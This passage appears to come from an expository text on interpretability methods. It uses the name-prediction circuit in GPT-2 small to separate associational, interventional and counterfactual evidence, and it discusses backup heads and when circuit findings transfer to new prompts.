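In the name task, accurate prediction can reveal little about the algorithm. A variable for "first name" or "second name" fits the three-step algorithm, the rule about the subject of the last clause, and the weighing account, because all three end by selecting one of the two names. If the variable predicts correct answers on Chinese names, that supports all three equally. To choose between them, researchers need prompts or swaps for which the accounts predict different results, such as those in which both names appear twice.

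Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a more general way to match such claims to the evidence. They use three levels from the study of causation:

- **Association** means that two things go together. De Varda and colleagues' main correlations between circuit activity and right answers are at this level, though they also confirmed them with interventions.
- **Intervention** means that changing one thing changes another, usually on average over a set of prompts. Ablations and interchange interventions provide this kind of evidence.
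- **Counterfactual** claims concern a particular case. For example, GPT-2 small would not have answered "Mary" to this prompt without its name movers.

Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

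One of their examples applies directly to the name circuit. If intervening on a set of parts changes the model's behaviour, this shows that the parts can influence the answer, but not that the model needs them or that no other parts could do the same work. Calling them "the mechanism" suggests both of these further claims. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads took over, which shows that parts can influence the answer without being the only ones able to do the work.

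Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a network by running the same prompt again with some heads disabled, but they also have to decide what to hold fixed. If they disable the name movers in GPT-2 small and let the later heads react, the score barely falls. If they also hold the later heads at their normal values, those heads can't compensate, and the score should fall further. The two experiments therefore support different conclusions about whether the model needed its name movers.

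Joshi and colleagues ask for the same precision about new inputs. In causal inference, the theory of transportability specifies when an effect measured in one population will carry over to another. For a circuit, this means stating what has to stay the same for an intervention to keep its effect. "Exactly one of the two names appears once" is one such condition, and the prompts with a repeated Mary show that it matters. Because of the backup heads, a second condition has to specify which other parts of the network are free to respond.
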